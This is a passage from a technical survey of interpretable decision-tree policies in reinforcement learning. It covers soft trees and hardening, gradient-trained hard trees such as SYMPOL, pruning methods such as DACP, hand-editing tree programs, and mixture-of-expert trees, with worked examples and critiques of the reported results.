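4. A tree learns the task by reinforcement learning, using the network's output as its features. It tests one feature at a time and has short linear formulas in its leaves.

In the skiing game, a grid world and a driving simulator, the tree achieved higher returns than a neural network that used the same features. Its returns were close to those of a network that learned directly from the images. The study did not test whether people understood the trees.

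The tree shows how the features lead to an action, but not how the network derived those features from the image. A path such as "no wall ahead and the ball is visible, so move forward" is a correct account of the decision only if there is no wall. In the grid world, the small network predicted its four yes-or-no features with accuracies between 97.2 and 100 per cent. If the errors are independent, at least one of the four is wrong in about 7 per cent of images. In those cases, the reader would see a false statement and an action that follows sensibly from it.

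In the driving simulator, one feature had a much larger mean squared error (1.153) than the other position features (below 0.03). Judging by the order of the feature list, it is the position of the car ahead in the same lane. A test on the distance to that car would be easy to read but could often be wrong.

Even these figures compare the network only with the generated code, which also contains errors. In some of the labelled skiing images that guided the code, the model had marked the skier as decoration and a meaningless patch as the skier. iTRACE generates 50 versions of the code and keeps the one whose output agrees with the most others. In the skiing game, 72 per cent of the versions agreed. In each of the other two tasks, the largest group that agreed was 4 per cent (two versions), partly because the versions scaled distances differently. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which chose the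 features and wrote the code, date from 2024. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes, but better code would not make the small network readable.

An advantage of named features over the hidden values inside an ordinary network is that people can check them. Someone can label a few hundred images by hand and measure how often "wall ahead" is correct, particularly in the states where the tree relies on it. The iTRACE study reports no such check.

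## Training soft trees by gradient and hardening them

Most of the methods covered so far search for a tree, whereas neural networks learn by gradient descent. Gradient descent calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the result, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that improves it. PPO and many other reinforcement learning algorithms depend on gradient descent, so a tree that could learn this way could replace the network in them.

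### Why an ordinary tree has no useful gradient

A cart-pole tree might test whether the pole's angle is above 0.02 radians. If the pole leans by 0.05 radians, raising the threshold to 0.021 has no effect, because the state still reaches the same leaf. The action can change only when the threshold passes 0.05, and then it changes all at once. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jump, so it cannot be used to decide which way to move the threshold. Choosing the feature poses a similar problem, because a test on the angle cannot change gradually into a test on the turning speed. For this reason, Vos and Verwer left the choice of tests in DTPO to a regression-tree algorithm.

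A soft tree avoids the jump by replacing each yes-or-no test with a probability. Suárez and Lutsko proposed an early version for supervised learning in 1999. At node $n$, the probability of going right is

$$p_n(x) = \sigma\bigl(\alpha\,(w_n \cdot x - b_n)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $x$ is the state, $w_n$ holds one weight for each feature, $b_n$ is the threshold and $\alpha$ sets how steeply the probability rises around it. The state goes down both branches at once, with weight $p_n$ on the right and $1-p_n$ on the left. Multiplying these weights along a path gives the path probability $P_l(x)$ of leaf $l$, and the policy is the average of all the leaves, weighted by path probability:

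$$\pi(a \mid x) = \sum_l P_l(x)\,\pi_l(a),$$

where $\pi_l(a)$ is the probability that leaf $l$ gives to action $a$.

### A soft tree worked out by hand

Take a cart-pole tree of depth 2 that uses only the pole's angle $\theta$ and turning speed $\omega$, both rescaled to run from −1 to 1. In the current state the pole leans right ($\theta = 0.5$) but is swinging left as fast as it can ($\omega = -1$). With $\alpha = 1$, the three nodes give:

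- **Top node:** $2\theta + 1.8\omega = -0.8$, so the probability of going right is 0.310.
- **Left node:** $\theta + 2\omega = -1.5$, which gives 0.182.
- **Right node:** $2\theta + \omega - 0.5 = -0.5$, which gives 0.378.

| Leaf | Path probability | Leaf's probability of "push right" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then left | 0.690 × 0.818 = 0.564 | 0.1 | 0.056 |
| Left, then right | 0.690 × 0.182 = 0.126 | 0.6 | 0.076 |
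| Right, then left | 0.310 × 0.622 = 0.193 | 0.4 | 0.077 |
| Right, then right | 0.310 × 0.378 = 0.117 | 0.9 | 0.105 |

The products add up to 0.314, so the tree pushes left with a probability of about 0.69. Pushing left slows the swing. Raising the top node's threshold by 0.1 would lower the sum to about 0.306. Gradient descent needs small, smooth changes like this one, and adjusting any weight, threshold or leaf in the tree produces them.

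The response is proportional to $\alpha\,p(1-p)$. A steeper sigmoid makes the soft tree more like an ordinary one, but it also flattens the curve everywhere except close to the threshold. If the top node were ten times steeper, its threshold would have less than a sixtieth of its current effect in this state.

### Hardening, and how it can change the action

People cannot easily follow a tree that uses every leaf and every feature for each decision. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore harden the soft tree once training is over:

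1. At each node, keep the feature with the largest weight and drop the others.
2. Divide the threshold by that weight, so that it applies to the feature itself.
3. Replace the sigmoid with a yes-or-no test.
4. In each leaf, keep only the most probable action.

In the example, the top node becomes "is $\theta$ above 0?" and the right node becomes "is $\theta$ above 0.25?". The angle is 0.5, so the state goes right twice and reaches the leaf that favours pushing right. The hardened tree therefore always pushes right in this state, whereas the soft tree preferred left. The top node's weights were 2 for the angle and 1.8 for the turning speed, so hardening dropped a feature almost as important as the one it kept. In this state, the turning speed had been decisive.

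Dropping features caused this flip. If the nodes had kept all their weights and only sent the state down the likelier branch, the state would have reached the first leaf and the tree would still have pushed left. But this rounding can also change an action by itself. Suppose a tree with one test takes the left branch with probability 0.51, and its leaves give "push right" probabilities of 0.45 on the left and 0.9 on the right. The weighted average is 0.67, so the soft tree pushes right. The hardened tree takes the left branch, where "push left" has a probability of 0.55, so it pushes left.

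The first step is also unreliable because, as with oblique tests, a weight's size is a poor measure of a feature's importance. Silva and colleagues and *CDT* both write this step without absolute values, so, read literally, it would rank a weight of 0.1 above a weight of −5.

### What hardening costs an agent

Researchers have used soft trees both as surrogates and as native trees. Coppens, Efthymiadis and colleagues (2019) fitted soft trees of a fixed depth to policies that agents had already learned, so Saulières lists their work among surrogate trees. Silva and colleagues trained the soft tree as the agent, so Saulières lists their work among policies that are understandable in themselves. This second label fits only loosely, because people read the hardened tree, which is an approximate copy of the soft tree that learned the task.

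Silva and colleagues first asked whether the leaves should hold Q-values or action probabilities. They studied a row of four states in which the agent should move right from the first two and left from the others, so the ideal threshold is 2.5. They fixed the leaves at good values and examined how training would move the threshold. With Q-learning, the update was zero at five thresholds, so learning could stall at a wrong one. With a policy gradient, which adjusts the action probabilities directly, the update was zero at only one threshold, either 2.465 or 2.535 depending on the starting state. Based on this result, they used PPO, a policy-gradient method, for all their experiments, although one small task cannot settle the question.

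The table gives the average returns of their best agents. The last column is for a plain CART tree fitted to recordings of the best model on each task.

| Task | Network | Soft tree | Hardened tree | Cloned CART tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 499.5 | 66.3 |
| Lunar lander | 87.7 | 97.9 | −88 | −280.9 |
| Wildfire tracking | −86.7 | −32.0 | −36.4 | −67.9 |
| StarCraft II mini-game | 6.6 | 6.6 | 4.2 | −3.0 |

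Hardening barely reduced performance on cart-pole and reduced it only a little in wildfire tracking, where two drones follow two spreading fires. The hardened wildfire tree never selects the actions "south" and "east", which makes sense because the simulated fires always spread north-west. On lunar lander, however, hardening turned a policy slightly better than the network into one that loses points on average.

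The paper describes the hardened trees as up to seven times better than a CART tree. But that CART tree was trained by behaviour cloning, which does poorly for reasons unrelated to soft trees, and the comparison leaves out DAgger and VIPER. The reported threefold improvement on lunar lander is a ratio of two negative returns, so it has no clear meaning.

Silva and colleagues also trained rule lists, in which every passed test leads straight to an action. Rule lists lost more performance than trees when hardened. In the StarCraft II game, where three units hunt for enemies, the soft rule list had the best return of any model (11.3), but its hardened version scored 0.7.

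### Learning features before testing them

*CDT* bases its cascading decision tree on a hand-written controller for lunar lander. The controller first calculates two intermediate quantities, roughly how far to turn and how hard to hover, and then uses them to choose an action. An ordinary tree for the same controller repeats the same group of tests on several branches.

A cascading tree separates the two stages. The first tree sends the state to a leaf that holds formulas for a few new features, each a weighted sum of the original ones. The second tree tests only these new features, and its leaves hold the action probabilities. All the leaves of the first tree share the same second tree, so the tests do not have to be repeated. With eight original features, four learned ones and four actions, a cascade with depths of 2 and 3 has 222 parameters, while a soft tree of depth 5 has 407. (The paper's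 worked example gives the second figure as 343, which contradicts its own formula and results table.)

In *CDT*'s imitation experiments, the teachers were hand-written controllers. On cart-pole, a soft tree of depth 3 had a fidelity of 94.5 per cent and a perfect return of 500. Hardening cut the fidelity to 50 per cent, no better than choosing between the two actions at random, and the return to 42.5. A deeper tree did no better. A hardened cascade with depths of 1 and 2 still had a fidelity of 83.8 per cent and a return of 497.8.

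The cascade's advantage comes partly from its design. Hardening reduces each test to one feature but doesn't change the formulas for the learned features, so a test in the second tree is still an oblique test on the original features, whereas a hardened soft tree tests only one original feature at a time. In the hardened cascade for cart-pole, 16 of the 32 parameters are weights in the formulas for the learned features.

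On lunar lander, even the cascade lost most of its return when hardened. With trees of depths 3 and 2, its return fell from 199.5 to 7.1, with large differences between episodes. Hardening only the second tree left a return of 150.8, while hardening only the first left −14.2. This fits the explanation above, because the first tree tests the original features and loses the most information when it drops all but one of them. *CDT* advises against explaining an agent through trees that imitate it, both because of these losses and because repeated runs produced different trees.

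### Growing a soft tree

A soft tree normally has a fixed shape, since gradient descent can adjust numbers but cannot add a node. Pace, Chan and van der Schaar (2022), in *POETREE*, combine it with a growing procedure. They wanted to describe how doctors make decisions, using only past records, so they could neither test a policy on patients nor ask for new labels. For a recorded action $a$, the main part of the training loss is

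$$L = -\sum_l P_l(x)\,\log \pi_l(a),$$

which penalises each leaf for giving the doctor's action a low probability, in proportion to how much of the state reaches that leaf. The tree grows as follows:

1. Start with one test and two leaves, and train them.
2. Replace a leaf with a new test and two leaves, and train only the new parts.
3. Keep the change if it improves predictions on records held back from training. Otherwise restore the leaf and leave it alone from then on.
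4. When no leaf remains to be tried, train the whole tree together and remove branches that states rarely reach.

Trees grown this way had about 40 per cent fewer parameters than fixed trees of the same depth. To make the trees readable, Pace and colleagues harden each test by keeping only its largest weight. They also suggest penalising the total size of the weights during training, so that the weights they later drop are already small.

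Doctors also take a patient's history into account, so each leaf outputs a short list of numbers that summarises it. The tree receives this list as extra input at the next visit, which lets the tests that matter change from visit to visit. Trained on records of 1,625 people in a study of Alzheimer's disease, the tree learned that doctors order another brain scan for a patient with a shrunken hippocampus and moderate symptoms, but stop once severe dementia makes the diagnosis certain. This matches published guidelines.

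The tree predicted these scan orders with an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.53 for a tree without history and 0.59 for a recurrent neural network. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen visit with a scan above one without. Guessing would score 0.5, so none of the models predicted the orders well. The main results give only one score for the tree, not separate scores for the soft version and the hardened one that a doctor would read.

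Gradient training can also start from a tree that already contains a published guideline. When Pace and colleagues did this, training took less time and the predictions were slightly better.

### Keeping the tree hard during training

To avoid the damage caused by hardening a tree at the end of training, Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, harden it at every step, using the straight-through trick. Whenever the tree chooses an action, each node uses only the weight with the largest absolute value and sends the state down a single branch. When the training program calculates the gradient, it treats these hard choices as the smooth functions they replaced.

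This gradient is an approximation, since the true one is zero. But the agent gathers all its experience with the hard tree, so training can correct mistakes that hardening would otherwise introduce at the end. In the worked example, the agent would push right, and the pole would swing further out of control. The weight on turning speed still receives a gradient even though the node is not using it, so that weight could grow from 1.8 to above 2, and the node would then test speed instead.

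Paleja and colleagues designed the trees for continuous actions, and each leaf can hold a short linear formula instead of a constant. The user sets how many features a formula may contain. On the inverted pendulum, trees reached the maximum return with eight leaves when each formula had one feature, four leaves when it had two, and two leaves when it had three, so a tree can have fewer leaves if its formulas are longer. On lunar lander, the return of trees with eight leaves rose from 190.1 with one feature per formula to 258.4 with two and 300.5 with all eight features. The largest network had a return of 298.5.

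Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, apply the same principle to trees with plain leaves. In their method, SYMPOL, every node stores a score and a threshold for each feature. When the tree chooses an action, each node takes the feature with the highest score, compares it with that feature's threshold, and rounds the sigmoid to 0 or 1. The gradient again passes straight through the rounding. PPO trains the tree as it would a network. The critic is an ordinary neural network, since it doesn't need to be interpretable.

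Hard trees are difficult to train steadily because a change to the top test can send many states to different leaves at once. Marton and colleagues therefore collect more experience between updates as training goes on, up to 128 times the initial amount, and enlarge the training batches at the same rate. They also shrink the feature scores slightly at each step so that a node can more easily switch features. A million steps of training took less than 30 seconds on average.

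The table compares returns from the two studies. The figures from Paleja and colleagues are for trees with 16 constant leaves and for their largest network.

| Task | Study | Network | Soft tree | Hardened after training | Hard during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | Paleja and colleagues | 478.2 | 464.7 | −43,526 | 374.2 |
| Multi-lane ring road | Paleja and colleagues | 1,011.9 | 1,248.0 | 664.5 | 1,271.7 |
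| Figure-of-eight road | Paleja and colleagues | 1,104.3 | 1,033.2 | 322.9 | 1,003.8 |
| Cart-pole | Marton and colleagues | 500 | 500 | 128 | 500 |
| Lunar lander | Marton and colleagues | 241 | −124 | −221 | −57 |
| Pendulum | Marton and colleagues | −191 | −310 | −1,343 | −323 |
| Grid world with lava | Marton and colleagues | 0.760 | 0.953 | 0.381 | 0.953 |

Trees that were hard throughout training did far better than trees hardened afterwards on every task in the table. The cart-pole row also shows how unpredictable hardening after training is. Silva and colleagues' method lowered the score of their own best tree by half a point, but it lowered the score of Marton and colleagues' tree by 372 points.

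The case against imitation is weaker. Paleja and colleagues also used DAgger to fit plain trees to the large network, and these did better than their constant-leaf trees on three of the six tasks, including the figure-of-eight road, where the DAgger tree scored 1,113.8. The paper's headline claim that its trees beat deep networks by up to 33 per cent also needs qualifying. It refers to the multi-lane ring, and the figure matches an average over three networks of very different sizes. The best of these networks scored 1,239.5, about 3 per cent below the best tree.

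Marton and colleagues say that SYMPOL has no information loss, meaning that the tree a person reads is the same one that was trained. They measured the drop in performance between training and use with Cohen's d, a difference in averages divided by the spread of the results, where values above 0.8 count as large. It was 3.13 for hardened soft trees and −0.02 for SYMPOL. Avoiding this loss doesn't guarantee a good policy, though, and on lunar lander SYMPOL's return was almost 300 points below the network's. Engelhardt and colleagues' oblique tree passed that task with three tests, which suggests that plain tests are part of the reason for SYMPOL's low return.

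SYMPOL's trees can have up to 255 nodes, but removing redundant branches left an average of 50.5. The imitation trees had 60.3 nodes at depth 5 and 291.6 at depth 8. The hardened soft trees were the smallest, with 16.5 nodes, but performed worst.

One of these trees revealed a flaw that was not visible in the agent's return. SYMPOL consistently solved DistShift, a grid world where the agent has to walk around lava to a goal that is always in the same corner. But its tree contained little more than rules for following the wall and avoiding lava, and nothing about finding the goal. When Marton and colleagues then moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as did the neural networks they tested. After they retrained it on random layouts, its new tree included rules for identifying the goal, and the agent solved those layouts. DistShift is designed to provoke this kind of failure, so they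 knew where to look, but the fault was visible in the tree before any test on new layouts.

### Where gradient-trained trees stand

The doctoral thesis *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, March 2026) places SYMPOL within a wider programme. The same technique now trains single trees on small tables of data, ensembles on larger ones, and models that combine several types of data. In each case, gradient descent adjusts every test together, which avoids CART's greedy search.

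The evidence for agents is still narrow. The thesis, like the 2024 paper, evaluates SYMPOL on control tasks and small grid worlds. Marton also says that tree-based models have struggled with reinforcement learning, time series, images and text, and attributes this both to how trees learn and to their basic structure. Gradient training addresses the first cause, but plain trees trained this way still have the staircase problem.

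### Accepting lower fidelity for an exact display

In some games, the probabilities in a soft tree are worth keeping. A poker player who always bets with strong hands and never with weak ones reveals which hands are strong, so good play mixes actions in certain proportions. Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, fitted trees to more than 250 million decisions from a commercial poker solver, a program that calculates these proportions. Each leaf in their trees has one action, and the branch probabilities determine the mixture. If the leaves marked "call" have a total path probability of 0.63, a player following the tree calls 63 per cent of the time.

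Wang and colleagues harden only the choice of features, because rounding the branches would destroy the mixture. They compared two ways of limiting how the tree uses its 156 available features. One discourages large weights but lets every node use all the features. The other leaves each node with exactly five features by the end of training.

The tree that could use all the features was closer to the solver, with action probabilities off by 0.057 on average, compared with 0.087 for the five-feature tree. With three possible actions, an average error of 0.087 means that the tree gives about 13 per cent of the probability to the wrong actions. The five-feature tree also had a higher expected loss per decision, at 0.44 per cent of the pot compared with 0.21 per cent. Wang and colleagues calculated that, in two complete endgames, a perfect opponent could win about 0.14 per cent of the starting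 pot from the tree with all the features and 0.35 per cent from the five-feature tree.

They accepted these losses deliberately. In the more accurate tree, many small weights each had a slight influence, so listing only the five largest would have left out part of the reason for a decision. The five-feature tree displays every feature that affects its branching, and it has about 700 parameters instead of 19,000. Reading it still takes some knowledge of poker, and the solver calculates several of the features, such as a hand's expected value.

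## Pruning and editing a tree that is too large

Extracted trees are often larger than the task requires. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic fitted trees of up to 1,024 leaves to trained networks. Four leaves are enough for cart-pole, but their tree grew far larger because the limit allowed it. The mountain car trees were an exception and never had more than 340 leaves, even with a limit of 2,048.

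One cause is that CART chooses splits that make groups purer, even if they don't change any action. Suppose 100 states reach a node, 90 labelled "left" and 10 labelled "right". A test sends 60 "left" states to one child node, and the remaining 30 "left" and 10 "right" states to the other. The weighted impurity falls from 0.18 to 0.15, so CART accepts the split. If growth stops there, both leaves choose "left" and the test has no effect on the action.

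A tree can also contain tests for choices that don't affect the outcome. In *dtControl 2+ε*, Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026) describe a protocol in which ten processes pass tokens around until only one is left. An older version of their tool needed 1,317 nodes to represent a policy for choosing which process moves next. But every policy succeeds with probability 1, so the choices in that tree were arbitrary.

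### Edits that cost nothing

If two sibling leaves hold the same action, a program can replace both leaves and the test above them with a single leaf. The new leaf may match its own sibling, so the program repeats the step up the tree. The tree still gives the same action in every state, so its fidelity and return do not change.

*Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) removes two other kinds of useless test. The first kind has a threshold outside the feature's possible range. In cart-pole, for example, the episode ends when the pole leans more than about 0.21 radians, so a test for a lean above 0.3 never succeeds. The second kind has a result that an earlier test already determines. If the tree has found that the pole's angle is at most 0.02, it doesn't need to test whether the angle is at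 most 0.05. After this clean-up, the two trees trained for a cooking game had only two and three leaves.

### Cutting by depth, impurity or visits

Any further reduction changes some of the tree's actions. Ringer and Tokic compare three ways of choosing what to cut, and merge matching siblings after each cut.

- **Depth:** everything below a chosen level becomes a leaf with the majority action. This takes no account of what the lower tests do.
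- **Impurity:** a node becomes a leaf if nearly all its training states have the same action. With 98 per cent "left" and 2 per cent "right", the impurity is only 0.04, so the node becomes "left", even if the other 2 per cent are the states where the pole is about to fall.
- **Visits:** the nodes that the agent uses least go first, provided that the return holds up.

The visit-based method, Decision-tree Adaptive Constrained Pruning (DACP), works as follows:

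1. Run the tree on the task and count the visits to each node.
2. Select a batch of the least visited nodes. The batch size is the square root of the tree's size, rounded down to a power of two, so a tree with 1,024 leaves starts with a batch of 32.
3. Remove the batch, run the smaller tree and measure its return.
4. If the return is high enough, accept the cut. If not, halve the batch and try each half separately, down to single nodes if necessary. Set aside any node whose removal fails.
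5. Merge matching siblings, count the visits again and continue with the next batch. When no candidates remain, retry the nodes that failed earlier, and stop when none of them can go.

If only one node in a batch of 32 is essential, repeatedly halving the batch finds that node and removes the other 31 in 11 test runs, whereas testing each node separately would take 32.

The minimum acceptable return is

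$$R_{\min} = \min\bigl(\max(R_{\text{prev}} - \Delta,\ \Phi),\ \Gamma\bigr),$$

where $R_{\text{prev}}$ is the return after the last accepted cut. The tolerance $\delta$ sets the largest loss per cut, $\Delta = \delta\,|R_{\text{base}}|$, where $R_{\text{base}}$ is the original tree's return. The stability factor $\phi$ sets a floor, $\Phi = R_{\text{base}} - (1-\phi)\,|R_{\text{base}}|$. The ceiling $\Gamma = R_{\text{base}} - \Delta$ prevents one lucky result from making the next cut impossible.

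With a base return of 100, a tolerance of 0.05 and a stability factor of 0.8, the largest allowed loss is 5, the floor is 80 and the ceiling is 95. If the previous return was 90, the next tree must score at least 85. After a return of 82, the floor raises the minimum from 77 to 80. After a lucky return of 110, the ceiling lowers the minimum from 105 to 95.

The pseudocode in the paper's appendix instead takes the smaller of $\Phi$ and $R_{\text{prev}} - \Delta$, which would make the minimum in the same example 80 rather than 85. Under this rule $\Phi$ is no longer a floor, because a tree that has fallen to 78 may fall to 73 and then 68.

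### What pruning did to the return

Before pruning, the trees for the hardest tasks already had much lower returns than their teachers. The half-cheetah tree had a return of 5,023, compared with 8,898 for its teacher, and the tree for a two-legged walking robot had 1,815, compared with 3,917. On most of the other eight tasks, the tree's return was close to its teacher's. On the standard version of lunar lander, the tree did better than its teacher, 233 to 149.

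With pruning, the return usually declined slowly, then dropped sharply once the tree fell below a certain size. Ringer and Tokic found that DACP did best on most tasks, though they describe the differences between the methods as small. On cart-pole, DACP's last step reduced the tree from eight leaves to six without hurting performance.

The results are less orderly for the continuous-thrust version of lunar lander. The table shows some of the trees DACP produced for it.

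| Leaves | Average return | Standard deviation | Share of teacher's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 | 90% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 | 83% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 149.8 | 62% |
| 120 | 154.6 | 146.3 | 59% |
| 116 | 137.9 | 164.4 | 52% |
| 33 | 194.1 | 119.0 | 74% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 | 78% |
| 31 | 168.2 | 157.2 | 64% |

Taken at face value, the tree improved by 52 points while shrinking from 120 leaves to 32. The paper gives standard deviations, which measure how much single episodes vary, but not the number of episodes, which is also needed to calculate the uncertainty of an average. With ten episodes per tree, the standard error of the difference would be about 54 points, so chance could easily explain the improvement. With 100 episodes per tree, the standard error would be about 17 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. Kohler and colleagues used 100 episodes per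 policy in the 2025 benchmark that Ringer and Tokic adapted.

The neighbouring trees suggest that part of the improvement is real. The paper lists five trees with 29 to 33 leaves, which averaged 187, and five with 116 to 126 leaves, which averaged 148. Every tree in the smaller group scored higher than any in the larger one. But chance probably raised the 32-leaf tree's score, since removing one more leaf lowered the return by 38 points. The smaller trees' average of 187, or 71 per cent of the teacher's return, is a safer estimate for trees of that size.

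Pruning a tree further can improve it if an earlier cut removed only half of a manoeuvre. For example, one cut might remove the rule that straightens the lander but keep the rule that tilts it, and a later cut might then remove the tilting rule too. Ringer and Tokic suggest overfitting as a reason pruning sometimes raised the return on other tasks.

Noise also affects which cuts DACP accepts. DACP tries many cuts, so it will accept some harmful ones because the test episodes happened to be easy.

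### Why rarely used nodes can matter most

The large standard deviations probably reflect a mixture of landings and crashes. According to the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* page, a safe landing adds 100 points and a crash subtracts 100, on top of the points for position, speed and tilt. Suppose a successful episode scores 250 and a failed one −50. A tree that fails one time in ten would average 220 with a standard deviation of 90, and one that fails three times in ten would average 160 with a standard deviation of 137. These figures are close to those for the trees with 32 and 120 leaves. The average return therefore does not show the failure rate, which is more important for safety.

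Emergency rules are rarely used in a well-controlled system, so pruning by visit count tends to remove them early. Suppose a cart-pole tree has a branch that prevents a fall in one episode out of 100. Ten test episodes have only about a 10 per cent chance of including such a case. Even a perfect measurement of the average return would not prevent the branch's removal. If removing it lost all 500 points in that one episode, the average would fall by 5 points, or 1 per cent, well within a tolerance of 5 per cent.

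Counting visits makes more sense when the purpose is to explain a failure. *Counterexample Explanation by Learning Small Strategies in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2015) aims for small trees that show how a system can reach an error. It defines a state's importance as the probability that a run passes through it, given that the run reaches the target, and repeats important states more often in the training data. Because the target is the error, the states that lead to it get the most weight. If the target were success, states where the system narrowly avoids an error would get little weight, since few successful runs pass through them.

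Kinská and colleagues warn that one missing case can make a controller incorrect, and that weighting states by how often simulations visit them can give some states no weight. One of their alternatives, like VIPER's weighting, compares the values of the best and worst actions in each state.

### Checking every cut exactly

When a complete model of the task is available, a program can calculate the effect of a cut instead of estimating it from test episodes. Kinská and colleagues use a model checker, which computes the exact probability of success. Their tool tries replacing each node that has two leaves below it with a single leaf, and calculates the value of each resulting tree. It keeps the cut that lowers the value least and repeats the process until every remaining cut would bring the tree's value more than a chosen amount $\varepsilon$ below the best possible value.

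In their example, a robot on a hillside has to reach a repair site without hitting an obstacle, and each time it moves, it has a 10 per cent chance of sliding south. The exact tree for the best policy had 33 nodes. Leaving out irrelevant states, such as those the robot never reaches, reduced it to 21 nodes without making the policy worse. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the tree shrank to five nodes, and the robot goes up to the top edge, then right, then down. This route carries a slightly higher risk of sliding into an obstacle, but the probability of success is at most 0.001 below the best possible. Hitting an obstacle counts as failure, so this limit applies directly to safety.

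Pruning alone removed an average of 16 to 58 per cent of the nodes across 38 models, depending on the settings. The tool tried pruning only on trees with fewer than 50 nodes, because every possible cut needs its own calculation. With all its methods together and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the tool produced trees of at most 15 nodes for 30 of the 38 models. The tool needs the full model, as does the deductive synthesis that cut one tree by 90 per cent, and a full model is rarely available for simulated robots or video games.

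### Correcting a tree by hand

A person who can read a tree can also change it. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) presents INTERPRETER, which fits a tree to a trained network and rewrites it as a short Python program. Each test becomes an "if" statement, and each leaf returns an action. The tests use one feature or the difference between two, such as the vertical distance between the paddle and the ball in Pong.

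Their clearest correction is for Seaquest, a game in which a submarine should rescue divers. The agent's reward came from shooting enemies and not from rescues, so neither the network nor the tree brought the divers it had collected to the surface. Kohler and colleagues added one rule at the top of a 32-node program:

```
if diver_0.x > 0:
    return "UP"
```

The share of episodes in which the agent saved at least one diver rose from 18.6 to 98.5 per cent, with no retraining. But the new rule comes before all the others, so whenever it applies, the submarine goes up and the program skips the tests for sharks. An editor has to check what a new rule overrides as well as what it adds. Edits can also use only the program's inputs. If these leave out the oxygen level, nobody can add a rule for surfacing when oxygen runs low.

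In Pong, one of the program's six tests used the opponent's height, which normally follows the ball's almost exactly. The agent can therefore fail when the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Kohler and colleagues replaced the opponent's height with the ball's in that test. The program then played the normal game as well as before and no longer did worse against the motionless opponent.

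Even a simple edit can introduce an error. Kohler and colleagues show how to shorten a program by combining two tests into one, but in the printed result both branches return "UP", although one should do nothing. Copying it would change the policy, so a hand-edited tree needs testing just as a pruned one does. A tree edited to correct the agent's behavior also no longer explains the original network, which in Seaquest still leaves the divers underwater.

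Paleja and colleagues let ordinary users edit a tree in a study with 50 participants, in five groups of ten. Each participant played a cooking game with an agent four times in each of two kitchens. One group could change the tests and actions in the agent's tree between rounds, and another could only look at the tree. The editors achieved higher best scores than the viewers in the kitchen where cooperation was optional, but editing gave no significant advantage in the kitchen where cooperation was necessary. In that kitchen, a neural-network partner did better than every version of the tree. The network had also scored higher before the study began, so comparing it with the trees does not isolate the effect of editing.

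Language models can now do some of this editing. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a tree in Python for the same cooking game, revises the branches that caused problems, and keeps the new version only if it scores at least as high as the best so far.

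## Combining several trees

Some tasks are too complex for one readable tree, even after pruning. Researchers can then combine several trees into an ensemble, hoping that each one stays small. Whether this helps readers depends on how many trees they have to follow to understand a single action. Some ensembles use only one tree to decide each action. Others have a tree for each action or each agent, and the largest combine the outputs of hundreds of trees by voting or summing.

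### A gate that picks one tree

MoËT, which learned the diagonal border in the small grid world, is short for "mixture of expert trees". It consists of several trees, called experts, and a gate that decides how much each one counts in a given state. The gate calculates a weighted sum of the features for every expert and converts these sums into gate weights that add up to 1:

$$g_i(x) = \frac{\exp(\theta_i \cdot x)}{\sum_j \exp(\theta_j \cdot x)}.$$

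Here $x$ is the state and $\theta_i$ holds the coefficients for expert $i$. If two experts have sums of 1.0 and 0.15, their gate weights are about 0.7 and 0.3.

Training has to solve two problems that depend on each other. A tree can specialise only if the gate has already assigned it some states, but the gate can assign states sensibly only if it knows what each tree does well. Vasic and colleagues start with a random gate and alternate between the two:

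1. For each state, calculate every expert's responsibility, which is its share of the credit for predicting the teacher's action.
2. Fit each tree to all the states, counting each state in proportion to that expert's responsibility for it.
3. Adjust the gate slightly so that its weights move towards the responsibilities.
4. Repeat for a set number of rounds.

The responsibility of expert $i$ is

$$h_i = \frac{g_i\,P_i}{\sum_j g_j\,P_j},$$

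where $P_i$ is the probability that the expert gives to the teacher's action. Suppose the gate gives two experts weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in some state, and they give the teacher's action probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9. The products are 0.14 and 0.27, so the responsibilities are 0.34 and 0.66. In the next round, this state counts as about a third of a state when the first tree chooses its tests and fills its leaves, and as two thirds of one for the second tree. The gate also shifts towards the second expert in this state and others like it. Over many rounds, each tree comes to cover its own region.

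This procedure replaces the step in VIPER that fits a single tree, and the rest of VIPER's loop stays the same.

The finished model can choose actions in two ways. The soft version averages the experts' probabilities using the gate weights, while the hard version uses only the expert with the largest weight. The two versions can choose different actions. Suppose there are only two actions, and training has moved the gate weights in the example to 0.55 and 0.45. The soft version gives the teacher's action a probability of 0.55 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.9, or about 0.52, and chooses it. The hard version uses only the first expert, which gives that action a probability of 0.2, so it chooses the other one.

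Explaining an action of the soft version requires a path through every tree. The hard version requires one path, plus an explanation of why the gate selected that tree, which can be longer than the path. Lunar lander has eight features, so a gate for eight experts compares eight weighted sums, which together use 64 feature weights. Vasic and colleagues argue that hard choices do little harm, because training usually gives one expert nearly all the weight. On acrobot, however, the best soft models beat the best hard ones in both return and fidelity.

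### What the gate adds

Vasic and colleagues trained many models of each kind and compared the best ones. On lunar lander, a hard MoËT model had a return above 260, while the best VIPER tree reached about 215. Both exceeded their teacher's return of 190.9. MoËT's models also had higher fidelity than VIPER's on this task. On Pong, all the methods achieved the maximum score of 21, and MoËT again had higher fidelity. On mountain car, a few VIPER trees were among the best models overall.

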